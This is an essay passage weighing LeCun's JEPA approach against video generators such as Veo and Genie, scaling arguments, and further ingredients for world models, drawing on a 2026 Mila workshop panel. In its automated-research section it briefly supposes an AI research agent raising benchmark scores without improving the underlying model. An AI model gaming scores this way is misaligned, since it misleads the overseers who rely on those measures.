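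The most exact result is in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction*. Its model splits the data into important features and irrelevant noise, and each training view adds fresh noise of the same kind, multiplied by a factor α. If α is 1, the artificial noise is as strong as the natural noise. The question is how large α must be before a linear encoder learns to ignore the noise, given unlimited data. Suppose the important feature has variance 1, the views also jitter it with variance 1, and the noise has variance N. The paper's formulas then reduce to:

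- matching representations works if α > 1;
- reconstruction works if α² > 2N − 1.

When the noise is weak (N = 0.5), reconstruction needs hardly any artificial noise, so it is the safer choice. At N = 1 the two methods need the same amount. At N = 100 reconstruction needs α above 14, while matching representations still needs only 1. If α is too small, more data does not help either method, though it would help in supervised learning.

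The same paper tested larger networks on corrupted photographs. As the corruption went from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, which reconstructs pixels, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. BYOL used a different kind of network, so its figure is less directly comparable. Because DINO and BYOL are view-matching methods, these results are good evidence for comparing representations instead of reconstructing pixels, but only indirect evidence for JEPA in the narrow sense.

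The theory assumes that somebody knows which features are irrelevant. A JEPA has to learn which features to drop, and it can only drop those that are hard to predict, which are not always irrelevant. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes how a text encoder can lower its loss by giving different plausible completions nearly the same representation. If a sentence about a biopsy could end with either "benign" or "malignant", merging the two words makes prediction easier but erases the difference in meaning. The paper argues that images are safer because different visible contexts require different predictions. But a video can also contain an unpredictable event that matters, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

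Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, raised a related concern at the closing panel of the Mila workshop. According to an attendee's notes, *Panel Discussion*, he said that each problem has its own relevant abstract space and a network's learned space may not match it. LeCun proposed a hierarchy in which low levels keep detail for short-range predictions and high levels discard it for long-range ones. This is sensible, but it relies on the part of his design that does not yet exist.

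### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's data argument compares a four-year-old with a large language model. His slides give these figures:

- text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- vision: 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, yet a child takes in as many bytes through the eyes by age four. This comparison assumes the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, which is plausible at about 11 hours a day. One transcript of a LeCun talk has "60,000 hours", which must be an error, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.

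The arithmetic is correct, but bytes don't measure useful information. A child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes by this count and learns almost nothing from most of them. Text carries much more useful information per byte, because people wrote it to tell each other things. The problem is worse because LeCun counts every byte of vision here but says elsewhere that a good encoder should throw much of it away. Balestriero, who moderated the Mila panel, similarly said there that a representation should be measured by its usefulness for later tasks rather than by its raw information content.

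A defender could fairly reply that self-supervised learning depends on redundancy, because a network would have nothing to learn from a video if no part of it could be predicted from the rest. This supports only the conclusion that video is a large and underused source of training data, and companies that build video generators agree with that.

The quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. V-JEPA 2 trained on about a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it is far less competent than the child. Children born blind also learn a great deal about objects and space without visual data. Touch, movement and the ability to choose what to explore probably matter more than one would guess from the total amount of data.

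### Twenty hours of driving practice

LeCun says a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with vast amounts of driving data have not produced a car that can drive itself everywhere. The reason he finds most persuasive, which he gave at the Mila panel, is that a teenager can imagine what would happen if they drove off a cliff, while a system that learns only by trial and error must drive off cliffs thousands of times before it learns to avoid them.

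The comparison leaves out the teenager's previous 17 years, or roughly 90,000 waking hours at 15 a day. By the first lesson, the learner knows that heavy things are slow to stop and that pedestrians look before they cross. In the 20 hours, the learner only has to connect this knowledge to a steering wheel and pedals. LeCun would agree, since he argues that the earlier learning matters most. A fair comparison would therefore use a machine with extensive pretraining followed by a short period of practice.

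V-JEPA 2-AC follows that pattern: it was pretrained on a million hours of ordinary video, then trained on less than 62 hours of robot data. But researchers could also pretrain a video generator on the same video and fine-tune it on the same robot data. The argument about learning to drive is strong evidence that learning about the world in general makes learning a particular skill much faster, but it doesn't establish whether that general learning should use pixels or representations.

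### A world model or a policy for every goal

LeCun's most mathematical argument, which he made at the panel, is that a policy that can pursue any goal would need exponentially more bits than a world model. For example, on a board with 100 squares and four possible moves, a complete world model is a table of 400 entries, giving the next square for every square and move. A policy for reaching one particular square needs 100 entries, so a set of policies for every possible destination needs 10,000, only 25 times as many as the world model. But if a goal can be any set of acceptable squares, there are about 10³⁰ goals, and no table could hold a policy for each.

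Taken literally, though, the claim about bits is wrong. "Run this planner on this world model" is a policy for every goal, and describing it takes barely more bits than describing the world model. Bengio gave a better version of the argument at the same panel. Planning can keep computing for as long as a problem requires, while a policy network must answer in a fixed number of steps. The advantage of a world model is that it lets a planner spend more computation on unfamiliar problems. This may not matter for a single familiar task, and a policy can be easier to learn than a full model of the environment.

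Alessandro Lazaric, a reinforcement learning researcher on the panel, questioned whether the advantage holds in practice. He said a policy with enough training data also generalises to new cliffs. A planner tests many sequences of actions, some of which lead to situations that were not in the world model's training data, where its predictions are unreliable.

Searching through more plans can make this worse. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest score will look about 3.2 points better than it is, because the planner picks the plan with the largest error in its favor. Errors also accumulate over a long sequence of steps.

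LeCun again replied that the model should plan hierarchically. At the highest level, a plan to fly home to New York has two steps, so errors have little chance to build up. Bengio replied that the model should estimate its own uncertainty so that the planner can avoid plans that depend on uncertain predictions. Bengio's suggestion is easier to act on today, but a standard JEPA gives a single prediction without an estimate of its uncertainty.

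### Generators can handle uncertainty too

The main objection to LeCun's case is that modern generators have already solved much of the problem he describes. His slides show video predictions from 2016, which are blurry because a network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible futures. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the network predicts a faint ball on each side. A diffusion model instead turns random noise into one sharp future, so the ball rolls left or right depending on the noise. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that such random latent variables can represent several futures, so blur is no longer a good argument against generators.

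Standard JEPAs have their own version of the blur. Huang (2026) explains in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that squared error in representation space also leads to an average. The predicted representation can fall between "ball on the left" and "ball on the right", which matches no real scene. The encoder could avoid this by not recording which way the ball went, but a robot that has to catch the ball needs that information.

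Giakoumoglou and colleagues tackle this with a stochastic JEPA. LeCun's original design included a variable, z, for whatever the context leaves open, but they say that earlier versions used it at most to vary positions. They make z a random variable that stands for the missing content. During training, one small network sees both the context and the target and proposes a distribution for z. Another sees only the context and learns to propose a similar distribution. The loss penalises the difference between the two, which stops z from simply carrying the answer:

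L = ‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β × KL(distribution given context and target ‖ distribution given context alone),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, only the network that sees the context is needed. Each random draw of z gives a different prediction.

The stochastic version was slightly more accurate than I-JEPA on ImageNet, and its predictions varied about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in sky or grass. Its uncertainty estimates are still rough. They had a correlation of 0.33 with actual error across all patches, but an average of only 0.16 within a single image. They are therefore a better guide to which images are hard than to which part of an image the model will get wrong. This limits their use for checking whether a planner's estimate of the ball's position is reliable.

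Generators have moved towards compressed spaces. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as a grid with 48 times fewer numbers, generates in that grid, and decodes the result into pixels. This weakens any simple contrast between pixels and latent spaces. An important difference remains, because the compressed grid must retain enough to redraw the picture, including details such as leaves, while a JEPA's representation need not.

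*Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that whether that difference matters depends partly on how far ahead a system has to predict. Anirudha Majumdar, a Princeton roboticist, used to find the case for latent prediction convincing, but changed his mind about the near term after using Google's video model Veo to evaluate robot policies. Video models have a clear task and clear measures of quality, and the entertainment industry will pay for their development whether or not robots need them. They can also simulate the camera images that some policies need as input, so those policies can be tested in simulation. A JEPA can't be used this way because it doesn't produce images.

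Majumdar also notes that objects in video models' output duplicate, vanish or change shape, and that quality falls off after 20 to 30 seconds. He thinks predicting every pixel for several minutes, let alone hours, is extremely difficult and unnecessary. He expects video models to dominate world modelling in robotics for two to three years, until 2028 or 2029, and would bet that JEPAs will be a critical component in about five years, around 2031. To him, the open technical question is whether the features that are easiest to predict are also the ones a robot needs. DINO's success on many vision tasks makes him hopeful, but he expects JEPAs to work alongside video models rather than replace them.

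## The case for scaling the methods that already work

Majumdar expects video models to lead for a few years and then be used alongside JEPAs. Other researchers see no reason for that lead to end, and they make three independent arguments for scaling. Google DeepMind's video researchers think a network has to learn physics to predict video well. Admirers of Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) point to the history of AI, in which general methods with more computation kept beating methods built on human insight. According to LeCun, the leaders of the big AI companies hope that language-based agents will take over AI research and then solve robotics.

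### Learning physics by predicting video

Genie, Google DeepMind's family of interactive video generators, draws each new frame in response to what the user does. Unlike a conventional video game, it has no hand-written rules for gravity, collisions or light, so whatever physics its worlds follow must have come from training. According to *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), the bet is that a model able to generate accurate images of what happens next will learn the world's structure in the process.

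For a model that assigns probabilities to possible futures, a standard identity makes this argument exact:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true distribution of what happens next, q is the model's distribution, and H(p) measures how unpredictable the world is. Training can't lower H(p), so it can only reduce the second term, which reaches zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose the training clips show balls dropping into water, half of them wooden and half steel. A model that ignores the material gives floating and sinking a probability of one half each, which adds 0.69 to its loss on every clip. A model that has learned that steel sinks avoids this added loss. Learning any other regularity in the footage also lowers the loss, so a model that keeps improving must eventually learn them all.

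A keynote speaker at the Mila workshop used this argument when asked about video models that hallucinate, saying that maximum-likelihood training converges on the true distribution given infinite data and an infinitely large model. The speaker was almost certainly Sherry Yang of Google DeepMind and New York University. An attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, credit the talk to Shuran Song, but the organisers' call for papers, Zhang's *World Model Workshop 2026* (2025), and the co-host's wrap-up, Lambda's *Mila World Modeling Workshop*, both list Yang and not Song.

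Yang's answer is correct in the limit, but real models stop short of it, and we can't infer from the identity which regularities they will have learned by then. If drawing the ripples correctly reduces the loss a thousand times as much as predicting the sinking correctly, the model will probably learn the ripples first. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learn in a similar order. The guarantee also covers only situations that occur in the data, but a planner needs to predict the results of actions that nobody filmed.

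Yang's broader argument compares video with text. Translation, question answering and programming can all be done by continuing a piece of text, so one model can learn them all. Continuing a video could play the same role for physical tasks. A model that correctly predicts the frames after the instruction "cut peppers" has learned something about cutting peppers. Yang and seven co-authors made this argument earlier in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024), which estimates that YouTube alone has over ten thousand years of video. That is nearly 90 times the million hours that V-JEPA 2 trained on, so neither camp is likely to run out of video soon.

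Video with records of actions is much scarcer than video without them. Yang's team collected about 10 million videos labelled with details such as robot poses and joint positions, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and saw no sign that the gains from scale were levelling off. Fine-tuning one of these models gave a much lower loss than fine-tuning an ordinary text-to-video model. This suggests that models learn more about the effects of actions from video paired with records of those actions than from video alone.

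According to Tran, Genie 3 gets around the shortage by inferring actions from the differences between frames of unlabelled video. But a door in a video may swing because somebody pushed it or because of a draught. In the closing panel at Mila, LeCun said that nobody knows how to tell the two causes apart reliably (*Panel Discussion*). The problem affects a JEPA trained on unlabelled video just as much.

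### What Veo can do without extra training

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much Google's video generator Veo 3 had learned beyond making videos. They gave it a first frame and a written instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, and it returned an eight-second video. They generated 18,384 videos, on 62 tasks that they judged informally and seven that they measured.

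Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts. Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier, solved 14%. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, Veo 3's result would correspond to a success rate of about 14% per attempt, since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. If some mazes were harder than others, the average rate per attempt would be higher. One in seven is impressive for a model that nobody trained to solve mazes, but a robot that found the right plan that rarely would need a separate way to tell which plan was right.

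Veo 3 also traced the edges of objects, scoring 0.77 with ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised model. It separated the right number of animals from a scene in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could handle changes of colour and size, but it scored below the chance rate of one in three on reflections and rotations, so it seems to have learned a wrong rule for those.

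Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that video models will become general-purpose vision models, as language models did for text. They give no date. They point out that GPT-3 also did worse than specialised models on many tasks, but its successors replaced most of those models.

They also argue that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo can do, because the same maze could be shown as a grid, a Pac-Man game or an apartment seen from above, and a different prompt might work better. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. This is a fair reason not to conclude much from a single failure, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can blame any failure on the prompt. A system that understood symmetry also shouldn't depend so heavily on the wording.

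The study's evidence is weakest on physics. Veo 3 produced plausible videos of buoyancy, air resistance and soft objects colliding, but Wiedemer and colleagues made only twelve videos per task and judged the results themselves. They left measurement to existing physics benchmarks. A language model also rewrites every prompt before Veo receives it, and they think that model, not Veo, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To rule this out for mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve those tasks from the image alone.

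The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is large, but the study can't establish that scale was responsible because it compares two commercial products. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train the same design at several sizes and test each one.

### Genie and the memory of a scene

In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, a system that generates a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second. If the user turns away from a tree and then back, the tree is usually still there. Other systems achieve this by storing an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. Genie 3 has no such model, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency "an emergent capability".

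This is good evidence that useful structure can appear without anyone designing it. It is weaker evidence of an abstract state, because Genie 3 can refer back to the frames it has already generated. A model could redraw the tree from an old frame without keeping track of it while it was out of view. A better test would use something that changes while out of view. If the user looks away from a burning candle for a minute, the candle should be shorter when they look back, and no earlier frame shows it at that height.

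Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list sound, "advanced physics" and natural human motion among the model's features. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, the model builds on Gemini Omni, a more recent Google generator, and can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Longer sessions can still produce visual errors.

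Parker-Holder and Fruchter put Genie 3's visual memory at one minute, so the doubling took just under 15 months. At that rate, the memory would reach an hour in late 2032. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how far today's generators are from a simulator in which a robot could practise cleaning a house.

Gangwar explains that Genie 4 also uses another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for complicated events. Gemini breaks the requested event into smaller steps, checks them against the scene as it unfolds and revises them if the user interferes. This is a rough version of the hierarchy that LeCun wants, with a language model as the upper level. It supports the view that engineers can build such a hierarchy by combining existing methods, but it counts against the stricter claim that video prediction is enough by itself.

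Google calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". The columnist Eric Hal Schwartz, who quotes this in TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, is sceptical, and the headline includes the objection that convincing fake worlds don't mean AI understands the real one. That is true, but Google's claim is about training and testing agents inside those worlds, and a flight simulator can help train a good pilot without understanding flight.

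### Realistic footage and useful footage

At the Mila workshop, an audience member asked LeCun how he could defend JEPA now that video models make crisp, plausible predictions from a single frame. LeCun replied that a powerful random input makes crispness easy to achieve, and that there is "zero guarantee" that such a system represents the underlying structure of the world. He added that generated people still sometimes have six fingers.

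Badly drawn fingers are weak evidence against generative models, because a generator could learn to draw hands correctly and still not represent much else. A better objection is that learning to generate realistic video doesn't guarantee that a model represents objects. One generator might track objects while another combines remembered textures, and their videos of familiar scenes could look the same. But JEPAs don't guarantee this either, so both kinds of model need testing.

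An example from Yang's talk shows how hard it is to judge generated video by eye. In one video, a plate wobbled after the robot put it down, though it hadn't wobbled in the real recording. The notes present the wobble as physics that the recording didn't show, but a critic could just as reasonably call it a mistake.

Yang would rather measure how useful the model is. Yang thinks the best benchmark is how well policies trained inside the model perform in the real world, and how closely success rates inside the model match those outside it. For picking up and placing objects, Yang said, a model mostly needs to rank action sequences correctly and doesn't need pixel-perfect physics. Policies trained in video models have started to do well in the real world. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), they succeeded more often on a real robot than policies trained in a conventional simulator on three of four tasks.

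This is the right test for an engineer who wants a working robot, though success on a few tasks doesn't show how the model will behave on very different ones. Yang's answer also supports LeCun's main complaint about predicting pixels, because a model that only has to rank actions doesn't need most of the detail a generator produces. The remaining disagreement is about which approach produces reliable rankings at a reasonable cost.

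People who favour video generation expect models trained with today's objective to become good enough for robots to learn new tasks in unfamiliar homes. They expect the remaining errors to shrink as data and model size grow, while LeCun expects those errors to persist at any practical scale.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who later shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* on his website in March 2019. He argued that for 70 years AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, until a more general method with far more computation outperformed those programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly through massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.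 In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

People cite Sutton's essay in favour of scaling because language models appear to fit its pattern. Nobody programmed grammar into them, and they got better as companies spent more on computation. LeCun's full design can look like the mistake Sutton describes, since it specifies a hierarchy, a configurator and other modules in advance. On this reading, a simpler system with more computation will overtake it. LeCun disagrees because he thinks scaling can't make up for the wrong objective.

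But the essay gives no reason to prefer predicting pixels over predicting representations. A JEPA also learns from data, contains no hand-written knowledge of objects and can be scaled up with more computation. Engineers have to choose what the network predicts in both approaches.

Sutton doubts that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but said that they also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another example of the lesson. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, welcomed the interview as support for his own view.

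Sutton's objection seems to apply to web video too, because people chose what to film and the model can't try anything for itself. Yang's experience gives the objection some support. Yang's video model sometimes made wrong predictions because video didn't capture friction, force and sliding, and updating the model with data from the real robot raised success rates. This is a version of Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1991, so Sutton doesn't object to world models as such, provided that agents keep correcting them through experience.

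The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised the bitter lesson in *A Better Lesson*, published within a week of Sutton's essay. He argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved into the design of the networks. Convolutional networks, for example, can recognise an object in different parts of an image because people built that ability into them. More recently, DINOv3's developers had to invent Gram anchoring before the larger model worked properly. The bitter lesson is a good reason to be suspicious of LeCun's list of modules, but it doesn't help us choose which training objective to scale.

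### Letting AI do the research

The automated-research route only requires today's models to become good enough at AI research to find a method that can understand the physical world. They don't have to understand it themselves. LeCun, who described this plan at the Mila panel, accepts part of its premise. He said that reasoning with symbols is productive in code and mathematics, and AI systems have since produced proofs that support his claim about mathematics.

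Coding systems also benefit from generating many programs, running them and keeping the ones that work. Much self-supervised learning research could work the same way. An agent could write a new loss function, train a small encoder with it, freeze the encoder and measure its accuracy, all without a robot. Yang suggested at the panel that such an agent might even have its own world model, which would predict loss curves and running times. It could then skip experiments that were likely to fail.

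AI agents have been completing increasingly long technical tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the independent evaluator METR (2025) ranked tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task the best AI systems could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, two months into the period when LeCun expects a new paradigm. Expecting that researcher to produce a good world model requires further assumptions, including that skill at well-specified tasks will extend to choosing what to work on. An agent can easily raise an encoder's score on a fixed test, but no existing test can confirm that an encoder has kept all the information a household robot will need. An agent that optimised the available scores might therefore raise them without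 improving the world model.

The plan also assumes that research is the bottleneck in robotics. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time collecting robot data and waiting for physical trials. Even if AI made all the other work instantaneous, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). Good simulators would reduce the waiting, so the automated-research route is much more plausible if Yang is right about video models.

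If an automated researcher settled on JEPA, LeCun would be right about abstract representations. But he would have been wrong to advise people to stop researching language models, because they would have been a good way to find the method he wants.

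## The case that scale needs further ingredients

A third group of researchers doubts that scaling up a video generator or a JEPA will be enough by itself. They disagree about what is missing, so they are less unified than the other two groups. Several of them debated LeCun in the closing panel of the Mila workshop in February 2026, where he conceded some of their points.

The main written record of that panel is an attendee's notes, *Panel Discussion*, which contain some errors. They attribute remarks about language and video to "Shirley", which would mean the astrophysicist Shirley Ho. But the same attendee's *World Modeling Workshop 2026* attributes the remarks about language to Shuran Song, and it also calls Yang by that name, so the speaker was probably Yang. The notes also date the panel to 5 February, a day later than the tentative schedule on Mila's *World Modeling Workshop* page.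 Because the notes mostly paraphrase, they are more reliable for people's positions than for their exact words.

### Abstractions that can change

Bengio told the panel that he had been mistaken throughout his career in thinking of abstraction in a neural network as depth, a common view in which early layers represent edges and late ones represent whole objects. People construct new levels of description as they learn, without having to relearn everything else. For example, a driver who hears that a traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway like a wave can use the idea on the next journey. A trained encoder has no variable for such a wave unless its training happened to produce one.

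In LeCun's design, the level of abstraction depends on how far ahead each part has to predict. He compared the worry about fixing these levels in advance to an old dispute about convolutional networks, which merge neighbouring positions of an image in blocks of fixed size. Critics once thought the fixed size was a fatal flaw, but with enough data it turned out not to matter. Bengio answered that a good result in practice doesn't settle the theoretical question. LeCun's opponents also defend predicting pixels with much the same argument, which makes it an odd one for him to use.

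LeCun accepted that no single learned representation will suit every purpose. A representation good for prediction may be too irregular for a planner to search, so he would add a smaller, smoother one for planning. His configurator, if built, would also adapt the world model to each task, which is part of what Bengio wants.

### Uncertainty

Bengio's call for world models that estimate their own uncertainty is partly a criticism of how researchers usually train them. Suppose a robot has tried 100 ways of gripping a mug, twice each, and each grip's true success rate is 50%. About 25 of the grips will have worked both times. A model fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, estimates a 100% success rate for those 25. A planner will choose one of them, and the robot will drop the mug about half the time. A Bayesian model that starts with every success rate equally likely estimates 75%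 for the same grips, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. That is still too optimistic, but the wide spread is a reason to test the grip again before relying on it.

Bengio and his co-authors call such mirages "false treasures" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most earlier work in this area tried to compute a probability distribution over a network's weights. The paper instead proposes a single network that generates possible causal explanations of the data, so that the uncertainty is about the explanations rather than the weights.

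More data also helps. After 200 attempts per grip, the highest recorded success rate would be about 59%, close to the true rate. But nobody can record 200 attempts at every sequence of actions a robot might take. In a discussion with Manyika, LeCun agrees that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. How to do this well is still an open question, and the stochastic JEPA's rough estimates suggest that it isn't easy.

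Better uncertainty estimates wouldn't prevent every failure of this kind. When Yang's team rewarded a policy separately for picking up, lifting and placing an object, the policy got stuck at picking up. The fault was in the reward, so a perfect model of the physics wouldn't have fixed it.

### Cause and effect

When an audience member asked how a JEPA learns causal connections, LeCun said that it doesn't in any principled sense. Its data can have a causal form, because each record contains a state, an action and the next state, but the system does no causal inference.

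This can matter even when the data includes actions. Suppose a person operates a robot by remote control and pushes only the doors they have heard unlock. The robot's camera can't see the locks. Every recorded push opens a door, so a world model trained on the recordings predicts that pushing always works. If half the doors in the building are locked, a robot that pushes whichever door it meets will succeed half the time:

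P(open | push) = 1, but P(open | do(push)) = 0.5,

where "do" means that the agent takes the action regardless of anything hidden. More recordings of the same kind would not correct this error, and neither would switching from pixels to representations. LeCun's concession therefore applies equally to video generators.

LeCun added that people make similar mistakes, and that half of four-year-olds think moving leaves cause the wind. He was warning against assuming that causal reasoning emerges automatically.

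Bengio wanted models to answer questions about events that no agent could bring about. People can imagine what would happen if someone moved the sun, but a model limited to recorded actions and their results cannot represent this. LeCun thought a good world model could predict what would have happened under different actions, "within limits". Those limits may be acceptable for a household robot, which mostly has to consider things it can do, but would be a bigger handicap for a machine that does science.

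Bengio is trying to build a predictor of that kind, called Scientist AI, at his nonprofit LawZero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that Scientist AI's training data separates factual statements from "communication acts". For example, the sentence "the earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular author wrote it, and the model has to estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio's main motive is safety, since he wants a predictor with no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for such a predictor in July, but a framework can't show that the method will learn about the physical world better than a JEPA or a video generator.

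### Experiments the agent chooses

Schmidhuber wants agents to learn by experimenting, as a robot would if it pushed doors at random and soon discovered that half of them were locked. In his 1990 design, one network, M, predicts what the agent will sense, and another, C, chooses the actions. The design rewards C for finding situations that M predicts badly, because M can learn from them.

The simplest version of this reward, M's prediction error, has a well-known flaw. In a room with a light switch and a television that shows one of two patterns at random, M at first gives each outcome a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69 for both. After some practice, its loss for the switch falls to 0.05, but its loss for the television stays at 0.69, so an agent that seeks out high error will watch television forever. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the improvement in M's predictions.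 The agent then receives a total reward of 0.64 for the switch and none for the television, and it moves on to something new.

The random television poses the same problem as LeCun's leaves. A JEPA can leave the random pattern out of its representation, while Schmidhuber's agent stops looking at it. A robot could use both solutions.

LeCun agrees that agents need to gather their own data. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that systems trained only by observation have no built-in way to decide which data to acquire next and struggle to distinguish correlation from causation. Learning by action, however, can take a huge number of attempts, even for a simple task. They propose combining the two kinds of learning under a controller that decides when to watch, act or plan.

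They would make the controller's rules innate and find them through simulated evolution, in which an agent's whole lifetime counts as one data point. They think this would take millions of lifetimes. Simulating a million one-year lifetimes would take 1,000 simulators a full year, even if each ran 1,000 times faster than real time. Genie 3 runs in roughly real time, so today's video generators are far too slow.

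Schmidhuber told the workshop that M could first learn from all the videos on YouTube, and C could then learn to query M for information about, say, throwing. Experiments would then supplement web video, much as Yang's team already uses real robot data to correct its video model. Curiosity rewards have worked mainly in video games, and Dupoux and colleagues describe their use in robotics as limited.

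### Plans that rely on lower levels

LeCun's plan for flying home to New York has only two steps at the top level, but each stands for many smaller ones. Lazaric pointed out that a plan to go to the airport makes sense only if the lower levels can reliably handle whatever happens on the way. He regards this as a control problem, separate from learning good representations.

Suppose each of the two steps consists of ten actions, and each action succeeds 95% of the time. The plan succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), however good the top-level model is. If the robot can notice a failed action and retry it once, with the same chance of success, each action succeeds 99.75% of the time and the plan about 95%. The ability to recover from mistakes may therefore help a robot more than a slightly better world model would.

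Lazaric also doubted that the levels form a simple hierarchy. The representation a robot needs for moving a finger may be entirely different from the one it needs for crossing a room, with neither being a less detailed version of the other. That would count against LeCun's rule that each level keeps less detail than the level below.

LeCun hoped that the right components for each level would emerge from training, as a hierarchy of features does in convolutional networks. He admitted that too little work existed on hierarchical models "done correctly" to give a clear empirical answer. Most benchmarks also test visual recognition, which rewards high-level features, and a test of fine motor control might favour a different design.

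He expects every level to need its own prediction error and safeguard against collapse. He also said that completely generic ways of maximising information will not be enough, and models will need some bias towards the right types of features. This is a significant concession, because the theory behind LeJEPA recommends one distribution of representations for all tasks.

### Language and the house cat

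Someone, probably Yang, suggested text as the training signal for a hierarchy. Video alone may be ambiguous. A model may learn different hierarchies for the same movement from a camera on a robot's wrist and a camera across the room, whereas a written instruction applies to both views. With text, a model could also learn several levels without an engineer choosing a prediction horizon for each.

LeCun's reply that cats plan without language shows that planning doesn't require language, but not that a network can learn a hierarchy from video alone, because kittens' brains don't start with random connections. Dupoux and colleagues themselves stress that animals inherit a nervous system whose structure guides what they learn. A robot has no such inheritance, and text may be the easiest substitute to provide.

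LeCun accepts language as an engineering shortcut for tasks that people care enough to describe. Those would include most of what people want from a household robot, such as clearing the table, but the descriptions would leave out much of the skill involved, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Genie 4 already uses language this way, relying on Gemini to break complicated events into steps.

### Built-in three-dimensional space

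Scientific American describes a generated video in which a dog loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, which then turns into a sofa. One remedy is to give the model an explicit three-dimensional scene. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, founded World Labs in 2024 to build AI that better represents space and how objects interact in it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has raised roughly $1 billion, about as much as AMI Labs.

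Explicit geometry removes the need to learn some predictions. If a lamp is X metres to the right of a camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead, it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image's centre, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 800, a lamp one metre to the right and four metres ahead appears 200 pixels from the centre. If the camera moves two metres forward, the lamp appears 400 pixels from the centre. The model also keeps the lamp's position while the camera points elsewhere.

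A scene's geometry isn't enough to predict what happens when someone knocks over a lamp. World Labs' Marble generates consistent three-dimensional scenes from text, but 蒋 (2026) classes it as essentially a 3D video generator in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese adaptation of a New Scientist feature. By the article's standard, a true world model sits inside an agent and predicts the consequences of the agent's decisions.

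Genie 3's consistency without a stored 3D scene is the best evidence that engineers needn't build the geometry in. Shirley Ho's experience with scientific models points the same way. According to the workshop notes, Ho's group began with models that had a lot of physics built in and later moved to learning everything from data. In one experiment, pretraining on videos of cats and dogs improved predictions of supersonic gas, for reasons the group has not established. (Lambda's wrap-up instead emphasises Ho's call for world models that integrate structured knowledge from physics and other sciences.)

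Explicit geometry still seems safer to build in than most human knowledge, because the rules of perspective are exact and apply to every scene. It may become unnecessary if generators learn to retain scenes for hours instead of minutes.

### Many models in one mind

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks it is a misconception that the brain contains a single world model. According to MIT News, he told New Scientist that people can "run many different models depending on the context, task and goal". LeCun, by contrast, thinks the brain has a single configurable world-model engine, because people can work on only one conscious task at a time. This is weak evidence, since a brain with many models might also use them one at a time.

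Tenenbaum also thinks human world models do much more than predict. They include several levels of causal explanation, hypotheses that people can test, and models of other people's minds. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian looking at a phone can work out that the pedestrian hasn't noticed the car. Tenenbaum doubts that scaling up world models will reproduce all this.

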